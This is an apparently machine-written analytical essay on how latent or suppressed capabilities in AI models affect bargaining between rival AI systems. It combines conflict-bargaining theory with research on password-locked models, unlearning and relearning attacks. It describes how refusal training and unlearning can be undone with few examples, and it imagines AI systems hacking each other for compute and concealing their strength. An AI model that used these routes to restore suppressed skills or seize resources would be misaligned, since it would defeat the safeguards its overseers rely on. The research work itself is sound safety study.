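# Latent Capability and Realizable Strength as Evidence of Bargaining Power between AI Systems

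## How strength and uncertainty about it shape a bargain

When two parties bargain over something they could also fight over, the terms depend on how each would do in the fight. This holds for states and litigants, and would hold for AI systems too. Suppose that two AI systems, A and B, claim the same block of computing power, and that either could try to take it by breaking into the other's machines. A has scored poorly on every test of hacking skill that B knows of. But A's developer trained it not to hack, and A may still have the skill in a suppressed form that a little further training would make usable. B now has to offer A a share of the computing power. A small share will satisfy A if the test scores are accurate, but if they understate A's skill, offering a small share may start a fight that B will probably lose.

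The argument depends on how developers make AI models. A model's weights are numbers, often billions of them. Together with the code that runs the model, they determine how it responds to any input. Developers don't write these numbers by hand but set them through many small adjustments during training, and nobody can yet tell from the weights everything a model can do. Fine-tuning is further training on a comparatively small set of data. It can add a skill or a manner, and it can also undo the effects of earlier training.

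Suppression is anything that keeps a capability in the weights from showing. Developers may train a model to refuse certain requests, or to show a skill only after a particular cue. Unlearning is further training meant to remove specific knowledge or skills from the model rather than just keep them from showing. A's bargaining position may depend on how far the removal succeeds, which is an empirical question. A's expressed capability is what it does when run as it stands, with ordinary prompting and tools. Its latent capability is, roughly, what it does not show now but could come to do with far less effort than learning from scratch.

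Does latent capability give A bargaining power before anyone elicits it? And for B, are A's weights better or worse evidence of A's strength than A's performance is? No single published work answers both questions. Political scientists have worked out how strength and uncertainty about it affect bargaining between states, and machine-learning researchers have measured what suppressed models can still do. Connecting these findings requires some argument. This section starts with bargaining theory because it defines what "strong" has to mean.

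### The bargaining range

The standard model comes from the political scientist James Fearon, who asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states fight when fighting is costly and a deal on the same terms would spare both sides the cost. Let the prize be worth 1. If A and B fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and B wins it otherwise. Whoever wins, fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB. On average, A gets p − cA from fighting and B gets 1 − p − cB. A therefore does better with any share above p − cA. B keeps whatever A does not take, so B does better with any deal that gives A less than p + cB. Any share for A between those two numbers is better for both sides than fighting.

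If p = 0.6 and fighting costs each side 0.1, fighting is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so the bargaining range for A's share runs from 0.5 to 0.7. This range is 0.2 wide, which is the combined cost that a fight would waste.

A party's outside option is what it gets if there is no agreement. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (Powell, 1996) treats it as the power to impose a settlement at some cost, by legal, military or political means. Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, points out that lawsuits work the same way, since a plaintiff who would very likely win at trial can hold out for a better settlement and never go to trial. Strength can improve a party's settlement even when it goes unused. If A's chance of winning rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the bargaining range moves up to between 0.7 and 0.9, and A can expect a larger share.

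The result assumes that the prize is divisible, that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that p has one true value, even if the parties disagree about it. Fearon finds none of these assumptions especially demanding. The costs of fighting are measured relative to how much each party values the prize, so a party that cares little about the prize has high relative costs even if a fight would barely hurt it.

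### B's gamble

In the opening case, B does not know p. Suppose A is strong, with p = 0.8, if the hacking skill survives in its weights and A could use it in time. Otherwise A is weak, with p = 0.4. A knows whether it is strong, while B believes that it is with probability q. Both costs stay at 0.1, and B makes a single offer, which A either accepts or fights. A expects 0.7 from fighting if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and it accepts any offer that at least matches what it expects.

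Only two offers make sense for B. An offer of 0.7 satisfies A whether it is strong or weak, and an offer of 0.3 satisfies only a weak A. An offer between the two gives a weak A more than it needs and still fails to satisfy a strong one. An offer below 0.3 makes a fight certain.

| B's offer to A | B's result if A is weak | B's result if A is strong | Chance of conflict | B's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
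| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1, after a fight | q | 0.7 − 0.6q |

The low offer is better for B when 0.7 − 0.6q is greater than 0.3, or when q is below 2/3. B then fights every time A turns out to be strong, so conflict occurs with probability q. At q = 0.6, the low offer is more likely than not to lead to a fight, but B still makes it because it expects 0.34 from the low offer and only 0.3 from the safe one. Conflict is most likely when q is just below 2/3. Above that point, B offers enough to satisfy a strong A, and the risk of conflict drops to zero. Sechser finds a similar pattern when the uncertainty is about how much the other side would suffer in a fight instead of how strong it is. Threats succeed more often against targets that look tough, because the party making the threat asks for less.

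More generally, if pS is a strong A's chance of winning and pW is a weak A's, B gambles when q is below (pS − pW) / (pS − pW + cA + cB). In this example, the threshold is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. If the suppressed skill could only raise A's chance from 0.4 to 0.5, the threshold would fall to one third. So for any given level of suspicion, B is more likely to make an offer that risks a fight when the hidden ability is large than when it is small. Smaller losses from fighting (cA and cB) have the same effect as a larger hidden ability.

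If B could learn A's strength before making an offer, it would give 0.7 to a strong A and 0.3 to a weak one, never fight, and expect to get 0.7 − 0.4q. When q is close to 2/3, that is about 0.13 better than the best it can do without that knowledge. When q is close to 0 or 1, the gain is almost nothing. Evidence about A, whether from weights or from performance, therefore helps B most when B is quite unsure how strong A is.

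Political scientists call B's problem the risk-return trade-off, a name that Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008), in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, credit to Powell. They think the usual models exaggerate it by assuming that a refused offer leads to war, when the side that refused could make a counter-offer. In their model either side can do so, and if the dissatisfied side is patient enough, the two sides can haggle and then settle without any risk of war. The risk-return trade-off remains a possible outcome too, and it is the only one when the dissatisfied side is impatient.

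Two AI systems could presumably trade offers very quickly, which favours haggling. But A may need time to bring out a suppressed skill, which would give B a reason to force a decision early. Leventoğlu and Tarar mention a close parallel, a state that mobilises or finds new allies during the talks, though they leave it out of their formal model.

Their uncertainty also concerns costs, while B's concerns strength, which makes war harder to rule out. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay looked for results that hold under every bargaining procedure, regardless of who moves first or how many rounds there are, as long as either side can walk away and fight. They found that some procedures avoid war altogether when the uncertainty is only about costs, but none does when it is about strength and the costs of fighting are low enough. This is because A's strength changes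 B's outside option as well as A's own. In the example, B expects 0.5 from fighting a weak A and only 0.1 from fighting a strong one.

In the example, a procedure that never ended in a fight would have to give a strong A at least 0.7. It would have to give a weak A just as much, since a weak A could copy whatever a strong A says and does. That leaves B with at most 0.3. But B can expect 0.5 − 0.4q by fighting at once, which is more than 0.3 when q is below one half. In that case, B would not freely accept any procedure that guarantees peace.

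### Why A cannot simply tell B

Fearon argues that B's ignorance alone cannot explain conflict. Two rational parties with the same information should arrive at the same estimate of p, so if they disagree, at least one must know something the other does not. Each can work this out, and so has reason to distrust its own estimate. Both would gain by sharing what they know, because that would reveal a deal better than fighting. Explaining conflict therefore requires explaining what stops them from sharing it.

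Fearon answers that each side also wants a good deal, which gives it an incentive to misrepresent its strength. In the example, a weak A gets 0.3 if B believes it is weak, but 0.7 if it can raise B's belief that it is strong above 2/3. A weak A therefore has an incentive to announce that its weights hold a formidable hacking skill. A strong A would make the same announcement, so B learns nothing from it. Claims that take no effort to make change neither B's offer nor the risk of conflict.

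A signal can be informative if it requires a sacrifice that a weak A would be unwilling to make. States mobilise troops or stake their leaders' reputations for this reason. But such steps often carry a real risk of war.

A party may also misrepresent its strength by hiding it, because revealing it would reduce it. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked at once. Japan's army was relatively untested, and its leaders knew far better than the Russians how much a decade of reform and training had improved it. Japan also had a much better intelligence service. But it could not easily have used this knowledge to get the concessions it wanted over Korea and Manchuria. The Russians would have had no reason to believe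 a bare claim about the quality of Japanese forces, and a convincing account of how Japan planned to win would have made it less likely to win.

Like Japan, A has a thin or unflattering visible record, and the case for its strength depends on something its rival has not seen in action. But Japan had already trained its army, whereas A may still have work to do before its skill is of any use.

### From states to AI systems

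Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to AI in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, where they describe the same trade-off between asking for more and risking refusal. They warn that general progress in AI may not remove it, since the failure comes from the parties' incentives rather than a lack of ability. Making B cleverer does not change the table above, because B already plays perfectly.

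*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* applies Fearon's account to AGIs, AI systems with broadly human or greater abilities. If each side learned exactly how willing and able the other was to fight, peaceful outcomes would become available, so uncertainty about these facts leads to conflict only if something prevents the sides from disclosing them. AI systems might be unusually good at proving facts about themselves, but that doesn't mean they would want to. Clifton distinguishes an agent's chance of winning from the secret technology behind it. An agent may be willing to prove its chance of winning but unable to do so without revealing the technology.

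Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), worries that the strength of AI systems is hard to measure. The paper concerns conflict between AI systems and people, but much of it also applies to conflict between two AI systems. There is no obvious way to convert a benchmark score into a chance of winning a conflict, there are no earlier wars of this kind to consult, and models can behave in surprising ways outside the settings in which people tested them. With so much uncertainty, Goldstein expects bluffing to have a larger effect than usual.

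Goldstein also concedes that something can be hard to estimate without the parties disagreeing about it, and this matters for latent capability. The gamble above assumed that A knows whether the skill is in its weights, but A may not know, because its own developer may never have tried to bring the skill out. Suppose that neither A nor B knows and that both hold the same q. A's chance of winning is then 0.4 + 0.4q as far as either can tell, and A will accept 0.3 + 0.4q. At q = 0.5, B offers 0.5, A accepts, and they don't fight. In this example, a hidden skill creates a risk of conflict only if A knows more about it than B does.

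In June 2026, DiGiovanni took a different approach in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, which models two agents, Alice and Bob, in two phases. In the first phase, they may credibly commit to rules for how they will bargain, such as never accepting less than half. They may also gather information about each other's commitments or develop new capabilities. The second phase begins once each knows which procedure the other has committed to. They then state their demands and say what they will do if talks fail. If their demands are compatible, they split the resource. If the demands are incompatible, as when Alice has committed to demanding 50% and Bob 70%, both fall back on their outside options, which may mean conflict.

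As a deliberate simplification, DiGiovanni assumes that neither agent has private information in Fearon's sense. DiGiovanni expects real AI systems to have such information, but doubts that it would change much about which measures against AI conflict are most promising. The measures considered include safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way agents bargain that leave no party worse off, however the bargaining would have gone.

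That is a sensible choice for someone comparing remedies. In the model, Alice and Bob can know each other's strength perfectly and still commit themselves to incompatible demands, a danger that better evidence about strength would not remove. But the model doesn't help B. If the opening case had no private information, B would already know whether A had the hacking skill, would offer 0.7 or 0.3 accordingly, and would not need A's weights or test scores.

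## What it means for a capability to be latent in weights

Latent capability is, roughly, what A could come to do with far less effort than learning from scratch. This definition doesn't specify how much less effort is enough, or whose effort counts. If we read it loosely enough, every model counts as having every capability, and latent capability could not give A an advantage over anyone.

### Readings that include everything

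If a capability counted as latent whenever training could produce it, B would learn nothing from hearing that A had a latent hacking skill. A large enough network can, with the right weights, approximate almost any mapping from inputs to outputs, and enough training can overwrite all of A's current weights. A would therefore have the latent skill, but so would a network of the same size filled with random numbers. Inspecting A's weights would not help B either, because their current values would have no bearing on whether the skill counted as latent.

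In practice, what a model can be adapted to do depends heavily on the values of its weights. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to adapt two versions of the same language model, Olmo3 7B, to grade-school maths problems. The version with random weights got 1.1% of the problems right at best, while the version that had gone through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, reached 67.6%. A useful definition of latent capability has to distinguish between these two versions.

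Counting everything a model could conceivably write as a latent capability is also too generous. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. Hardly any token has a probability of exactly zero, so the model could write almost any text, including a working attack on B's machine. A program that picks tokens uniformly at random could write the same attack, but nobody would say it has a hacking skill. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would write a given 500-token attack on average once in 10^2500 attempts.

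### Accessible support

Both readings ignore the resources needed to produce a behaviour. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, account for them by defining a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce with finite budgets for sampling, search and further training. They mean this as a diagnostic idea and offer no single way to measure it.

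One taxonomy sorts behaviours by how easily a base model (one fresh from pretraining) produces them. The model reliably produces behaviours in "basins" under ordinary sampling. Behaviours in "tails" usually don't appear in a single attempt, but a large batch will contain a few. Behaviours behind "barriers" are harder to reach because they require a run of unlikely intermediate steps.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that an early code-writing model solved 37.7% of a set of programming problems with one attempt at each, and 77.5% when they drew 100 attempts per problem and kept any that passed the problem's tests. When they instead kept the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved only 44.5%. So a skill that appears only in the tail of a model's outputs is much less useful to someone who cannot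 recognise a success. A could easily tell whether an attack had worked, since it either gets into B's machine or does not, but each failure might alert B.

A can get past a barrier by changing how it searches, even if the steps are no easier. Suppose an intrusion takes five steps and A gets each one right once in a hundred tries. If A has to do all five in one go, it succeeds once in ten billion attempts. If it can check each step and retry before moving on, it needs about 500 tries on average.

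### How training reweights a model

Li and Liu use this picture to argue that a common distinction between two methods of post-training, the further training that developers give a model after pretraining, is too coarse. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning lets the model produce answers and rewards the better ones. Many researchers think supervised fine-tuning is imitation and can only bring out existing abilities, while reinforcement learning is discovery and can create new ones. Li and Liu argue that either method can simply shift probability among answers that the base model already gives.

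The mathematics is clearest for reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting away from the base model. The best the training can do is the distribution

q*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Here p₀(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives answer y to prompt x, and R(x, y) is the reward for that answer. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

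Suppose that A's base model writes a working attack once in 1,000 attempts, and that training gives a reward of 1 for a working attack and 0 for anything else. Training raises the success rate to about 13% with β at 0.2 and to about 96% with β at 0.1. On a test that allows one attempt per problem, A would seem to have gained a new skill, although its base model could already write a working attack on rare attempts.

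Multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero, and a very small probability is almost as hard to raise in practice. If the base model succeeded once in a billion attempts, some value of β would in theory make success common. But training can only reinforce answers that the model produces, and A would need about a billion attempts to get the first success.

For supervised fine-tuning, the corresponding factor is the ratio between an answer's probability in the examples and its probability in the base model. As the base model's probability approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit, and training can no longer be described as reweighting. Li and Liu take this as the natural boundary between eliciting a capability and creating one. Post-training elicits a capability when it makes behaviours within the accessible support more reliable, and creates one when it changes what the support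 contains. They distinguish four regimes.

| Regime | The behaviour in the base model | What it takes to make it reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Common under ordinary sampling | Examples or preferences that point to it |
| Tail reweighting | Rare, but present in a large sample | A way to pick out the rare successes |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Behind a run of unlikely steps | Search, tools, or rewards for partial progress |
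| Unsupported | Absent | New information, more pretraining or a different design |

Tail reweighting, which makes a model's rare outputs more likely, is easy to mistake for the creation of a new capability because scores can jump sharply. Researchers can check by sampling the base model many more times to see whether the behaviour was already there.

Whether a behaviour is within reach depends on the compute budget. A behaviour that appears once in 10,000 attempts is out of reach for someone who can run 100 attempts and within reach for someone who can run a million. Li and Liu accept this, and say that accessible support is relative to a model, a sampling method, a means of evaluating answers and a compute budget. This is adequate for B's purposes, since A's budget affects A's strength in the fight, but it doesn't give B a number for how far A is from a skill.

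### Measuring the distance in bits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues do give a number. They define a task T by a set of inputs and a rule for scoring answers. The task's complexity at performance δ, written C(T_δ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ. Its conditional complexity, C(T_δ | θ), is the length of the shortest such program that can also use a model's weights, θ. Without a model, a program that solved 90% of school maths problems would presumably be very long, since it would have to handle English and plan its calculations. With a language model, it might need only a few lines.

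The information that the model holds about the task is C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ). The subtraction matters because some tasks are easy without any model. A few lines of code can sort a list, so a short sorting program that can use A's weights is not evidence that the weights hold information about sorting. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that the difference could help in judging the risk of publishing a model. If the weights hold little information about a dangerous task, publishing them does not make the task easier.

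They tested three pretrained models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, which have roughly three, seven and 32 billion weights. The tasks were grade-school maths, translation from English to French, and following instructions such as "use only lowercase". They looked for short programs of three kinds: those that prompt the model with a few worked examples, those that fine-tune it on compressed training data, and those that add adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. Prompts generally gave the shortest programs and adapters the longest, with training data in between.

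Very short programs greatly improved the models' performance. Without help, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the maths problems. A program of 545 bytes, most of it ordinary code for running the model, raised Olmo3 32B's score to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, raised it to 78.4%. In translation, 499 bytes raised Olmo3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. A few hundred bytes were enough to make usable much of what these models had learned from terabytes of text.

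Reaching the best scores took much longer programs. Olmo3 7B needed about 625 kilobytes for its best maths score and about three megabytes for its best score on instructions. SmolLM3's maths score levelled off only at 6.2 gigabytes, about the size of a full new set of its weights. After the developers' own post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference, and the figure given in the paper's conclusion is under a kilobyte. Some of this drop may have occurred because the post-training data included training material for both the maths and the instruction tasks. Still, the drop shows a latent capability becoming an expressed one, since the developer has already done the training and the next user has to add almost nothing.

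All these lengths are upper bounds. A working program shows that the task's complexity is no greater than the program's length, but showing that it is no smaller would require ruling out every shorter program. No general procedure can do that, partly because some programs never finish running and no method can always tell which. B can therefore prove that A is close to a skill by finding a short program, but a failed search doesn't prove that A is far from it. The other term in the subtraction, C(T_δ), is even harder to estimate because that requires a good program that uses no model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not try to measure it, so they have no figure for the information that a model holds.

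The bounds can be very loose. The 6.2-gigabyte program for SmolLM3 stores weights produced by fine-tuning on a dataset of about four megabytes. A program that contained the data and repeated the training should produce the same weights and be less than a thousandth as long.

That shorter program would also take much longer to run. Program length measures neither the running time nor the work needed to find the program. An adapter may be small because someone trained it on hundreds of thousands of examples, but only the finished adapter counts towards the length. These omissions could decide the outcome of a bargain. If A needs a year to find a 500-byte prompt that unlocks its hacking skill, it can't use that prompt in a fight next week.

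### Eliciting and teaching

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) measure what a particular training run adds. They add up the model's prediction error on each training answer just before the model learns from it, then subtract the error the finished model would make on the same number of new examples. The remainder is the information the model absorbed about the task in general. If the answers in the training data are random, this remainder is roughly zero, however long training goes on.

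By this measure, eliciting a skill takes far less information than teaching one. Adapters began to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained weight when the skill was latent, and at more than one bit when it was absent. Donoway and colleagues also made an absent skill latent by first teaching the model a related one, multiplication, which cut the information it needed for the target task by a factor of ten to a hundred. Before any training, a model with a latent skill and a model without it may have identical scores.

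*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts trained weights instead of bits. In its experiments, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training a few thousand to a few tens of thousands recovered 95%. *Bits That Count*, which uses Donoway and colleagues' measure, reports that a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large part of a model's best performance.

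One example can have a large effect when a model already has the capability it needs. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reasonably answer "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". If it can already give all three, an example only has to show which kind of answer the user wants, whereas a model that cannot add would also need to learn addition.

### Four cases

Accessible support and conditional complexity agree on easy cases. They come apart on some of the cases that matter to B.

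Suppose that A has the skill to break into B's machine, but its developer has trained it to refuse. If a reworded request gets past the refusal, the attack is within A's accessible support, and the program that produces it is only slightly longer than the request. The skill is therefore latent under both definitions. An old idea in philosophy, that having an ability roughly means you would succeed if you tried, supports them. A strong swimmer who refuses to get into the pool can still swim. Likewise, if refusal training changes only how often A tries to break in, A still has the ability.

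This idea runs into trouble if the training works so well that no prompt ever gets A to try. Philosophers raise the same problem about people, since someone with a paralysing fear of water might swim well if they tried, yet be unable to try. Whether they "can" swim depends partly on what the word means. For A, the practical question is whether further training would remove the refusal, and how much would be needed. B will have to fight whichever model A's side is running by then, so it has no reason to care about the objection that fine-tuning produces a different model and the original never had the skill.

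In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained language models to hide capabilities that a password reveals. Suppose A is such a model and its password is twelve random letters and digits. The program that unlocks A needs only twelve bytes beyond the code that runs A, so its conditional complexity is tiny. But someone who doesn't know the password faces about 3 × 10^21 possibilities.

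Conditional complexity is the same for everyone who has the weights, because it ignores how hard it is to find the program. Accessible support can differ between parties, which is closer to what bargaining requires. A's developer can use the skill by typing a password, while a thief who copied the weights may be unable to use it, unless fine-tuning can unlock it with less effort than guessing the password.

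Unlearning might remove knowledge or only block access to it. The two results can look the same on a test, and we can't tell in advance from either definition which one a given method has produced. But we can use the definitions to compare the unlearned model with a similar model that was never trained on the subject. If the unlearned model needs a much shorter program, some of the knowledge is still in its weights. If the lengths are about equal, that is only weak evidence of removal, because both are upper bounds and someone may yet find a shorter program.

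Unlearning can remove a skill completely and still leave the model close to having it. Suppose that unlearning wipes out ten kilobytes of facts about one piece of software but leaves A's general programming ability intact. A program that simply contains those facts restores the skill, so the conditional complexity is only about ten kilobytes. If the attack had been out of reach without the facts, Li and Liu would call restoring them "creation", because it brings in new information. By Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure, the model would already hold nearly everything the task requires. Both descriptions are fair. Restoring the skill can take minutes for a party that has the facts in a file, but may be impossible for one that has lost them.

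Models that never saw a subject can differ widely in how much they would still need to learn. A network with random weights clearly has no latent capability in the subject, but a capable general model is harder to classify. It may have read about many similar operating systems but never B's, and a one-megabyte manual might teach it the rest. Similarly, in Donoway and colleagues' multiplication experiment, learning a neighbouring skill turned a task that needed teaching into one that needed only elicitation.

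### Latent for whom, and on what budget

Together these works suggest a definition that suits bargaining, although none of them states it. A capability is latent for a party, at performance δ and on budget b, if the model falls short of δ when run as it stands, the party can bring it up to δ within b, and the party could not bring a similar model that had never learned the skill up to δ within b. The budget covers compute, data, time, access to the weights, and knowledge of any password or method.

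Olmo3 7B shows why the definition needs both δ and b. Its best maths score, 67.6%, was latent at a budget of 625 kilobytes. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues used programs of about 12 kilobytes, the model improved on its unaided performance but stayed far below that score. Asking whether the model "really" had the skill before they adapted it adds nothing to these figures.

When B decides what to offer, it can ignore the comparison with a similar model, because a skill that A could pick up overnight from a manual is as dangerous as one already in its weights. The comparison matters when B wants to know what it can infer from A's weights. If any similar model could learn the skill just as easily, B learns little about how A differs from other rivals by finding traces of the skill in A's weights.

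The computing power used to pretrain a model can give a rough idea of how capable it could become. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026. Pretraining compute predicted how well models could do after post-training more reliably than the base models' scores did. Some base models scored lower than others trained with less compute, but the scores attainable after post-training rose steadily with compute. The gap between base models and the best post-trained ones was small on tests of knowledge and large on maths and instruction following. A base model's poor score therefore leaves more room for latent capability in maths than in factual knowledge.

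On four of the six benchmarks, the best attainable score for a given amount of compute stayed fairly stable over time, but in maths it kept rising. Newer base models may explain part of that rise, but so could better post-training methods, which also work on old weights. Hofstätter and colleagues note that people have sometimes elicited latent capabilities from models long after their release. A capability can therefore come within A's budget without any change to A's weights, because somebody has found a way to elicit it with fewer resources.

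## What it costs to bring a suppressed capability out

The realization cost of a capability is what A's side must use or sacrifice to turn it from latent into expressed. It includes training data, computing power, time, access to the weights, expertise, and any damage to A's other abilities. A party may have plenty of one resource but lack another. For example, a rich developer may own thousands of GPUs, the chips that train AI models, but have no good examples of the skill it wants to restore, while a thief with a copy of the weights may have the examples but only one rented GPU. Researchers have measured the need for data most carefully, and there is less evidence on the other requirements.

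### Password locks

Ways of bringing out a hidden skill are hard to study when nobody can be sure the skill is there. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) solved this by hiding skills themselves. They trained models with about seven billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model, usually one with a billion parameters. They then tried to restore the good answers without the password.

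Greenblatt and colleagues locked four skills: writing code, solving maths problems, explaining what is wrong with code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. On the tasks with written answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples were not much better than four. MMLU took a few hundred examples. They suggest this is because a whole written answer gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

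The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from Llama 7B, which often got the answers wrong, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their performance with the password. Adding more of these examples did not close the gap. This could be a serious obstacle for A, because if its hidden hacking skill is better than everyone else's on its side, nobody can write the good examples.

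However, the examples did not have to cover everything that was locked. Training on one area of maths restored performance in the others, and training on one locked skill could restore another, even when the two had different passwords. A's developer might therefore unlock hacking with examples of another skill it had locked at the same time.

Someone who can recognise good answers but cannot write them can still use reinforcement learning. In one version, researchers had the locked model attempt 640 problems, trained it on the 64 best answers, and repeated this 50 times, which meant generating and marking 32,000 answers. This recovered most of the hidden performance in writing code and explaining errors. It worked much less well in maths, where the weak model that the locked model was imitating hardly ever solved a problem. Reinforcement learning failed when the locked model produced random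 text. A developer who wants a lock to withstand this method should therefore make the locked model very bad at the task, not just mediocre.

These locks may have been unusually easy to open. The researchers had trained the strong behaviour specifically for each task, which probably made it prominent in the weights, and they did nothing to protect the locks against fine-tuning. They also worried that a lock added after pretraining might be superficial, so they trained tiny models, with 18 million weights, that had the lock from the start. Unlocking these took two to four times as much data, still a small amount.

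Refusal training seems no harder to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which fine-tuning on very little data undid a model's safety training.

### Relearning after unlearning

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, tested how quickly knowledge returns after unlearning. They used three models with roughly four to eight billion weights each and WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. After removing the biology knowledge, they fine-tuned each model on 100 biology questions for up to 100 training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights.

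They compared several unlearning methods. The simplest, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards to make the model less likely to produce the unwanted text. Their own method, LOCUS, first finds the parts of the model that the knowledge depends on most, then changes only those.

| Model and original score | Unlearning method | After unlearning | After 25 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
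| Qwen3-8B, 64.8% | Gradient ascent | 38.9% | 61.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, 64.8% | LOCUS | 37.8% | 44.5% | 58.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B, 60.9% | Gradient ascent | 38.6% | 57.8% | 60.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B, 60.9% | LOCUS | 39.0% | 44.2% | 55.2% |
| Phi-4-mini, 58.6% | Gradient ascent | 40.5% | 55.4% | 58.4% |
| Phi-4-mini, 58.6% | LOCUS | 39.8% | 43.9% | 53.8% |

Random guessing would score 25%, so none of the models had forgotten everything at the start. In all three models, 25 steps reversed more than four fifths of the effect of gradient ascent. The effect of LOCUS was slower to reverse, but 100 steps still reversed about three quarters of it.

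Das and Roy also tested for the knowledge inside Qwen3-8B with probes, simple classifiers used to predict the right answer from a model's internal activity. Probes got more than 76% right on the original model and about 68% after gradient ascent, but only about 31.5% in the layers that LOCUS had changed. Most of the model's score still came back within 100 steps, though an inspector relying on probes might have concluded that the knowledge was almost gone. Some of that recovery may have been new learning, because Das and Roy split their questions at random and the 100 examples could have taught the model facts that also helped on the test.

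A hundred examples is not many, but A's side may not have them, especially if its developer deleted the dangerous material after unlearning it. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) varied the data available to the fine-tuner. They used TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about invented authors and then has to forget some of those facts. They fine-tuned the unlearned models on the forgotten facts, on other facts the models were meant to keep, or on both, and measured how much of the forgotten text the models could reproduce, on a scale from 0 to 1.

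One of the methods they tested was RMU, a popular technique that scrambles a model's internal response to the forgotten subject. After RMU, a Llama model with one billion weights scored 0.105. Fine-tuning raised this to 0.420 with the forgotten facts, 0.412 with the kept facts, and 0.742 with both. In a three-billion-weight model, fine-tuning on the forgotten or kept facts alone had little effect (0.139 and 0.123, respectively), but using both raised the score to 0.755. So fine-tuning without any of the forgotten material can sometimes recover a good deal of it, depending on the model.

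Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned a one-billion-weight model that had never learned the forgotten facts, using the same two kinds of data. Its score rose only from 0.064 to 0.071, while the RMU model reached 0.742, so the RMU model must have kept most of what it had supposedly forgotten.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) lists earlier work in which forgotten knowledge returned after a single step of fine-tuning, or after quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision and needs no training data. In the paper's own comparison of 12 unlearning methods, those that produced similar forgetting on tests often changed the models' internals in very different ways. So if B knows only that A fails a hacking test, B cannot tell how hard the failure would be to reverse.

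### Why some changes last longer

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why recovery is fast. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a representation. Across many texts, these representations vary a lot in a few directions, called the main components, and only slightly in the rest, called the minor components. The main components carry patterns that many texts share, while the minor components carry details that differ from one text to the next.

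Suppose that unlearning has shifted the representations along some component, and that someone then fine-tunes the model on similar material for T steps. The theorem states that the share of the shift that fine-tuning reverses is approximately

1 − exp(−c · σ² · T),

where σ² is the amount of variation along that component and c is a positive constant. The time needed to reverse a given share is therefore inversely proportional to the variation. If five steps reverse 90% of the shift along a main component, they reverse only about 2% along a minor component with a hundredth of the variation. Reversing 90% there would take 500 steps.

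This happens because fine-tuning examples share the main components. Each example pushes the model back in much the same direction, so the pushes add up. The pushes along a minor component are weak, and those from different examples tend to cancel out.

A companion theorem explains why ordinary unlearning is easy to reverse. Unlearning also works through many small training steps, so it has its largest effect along the main components, where fine-tuning can most easily undo it. In Xiao and colleagues' measurements on Llama-3.1-8B, relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along the main components and much less along the minor ones. Both theorems assume that the network's outputs change in proportion to its weights, which is only an approximation, and that the fine-tuner's data resembles the forgotten material.

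The theory suggests that unlearning works better when it ignores the main components and changes the model along the minor ones. To test this, Xiao and colleagues divided the facts into two groups that shared as little information as possible. They made the model unlearn both groups, fine-tuned it on the larger one, and tested it on the other. The fine-tuning data contains very little information about the tested facts, so a recovered answer almost certainly comes from knowledge that was still in the weights.

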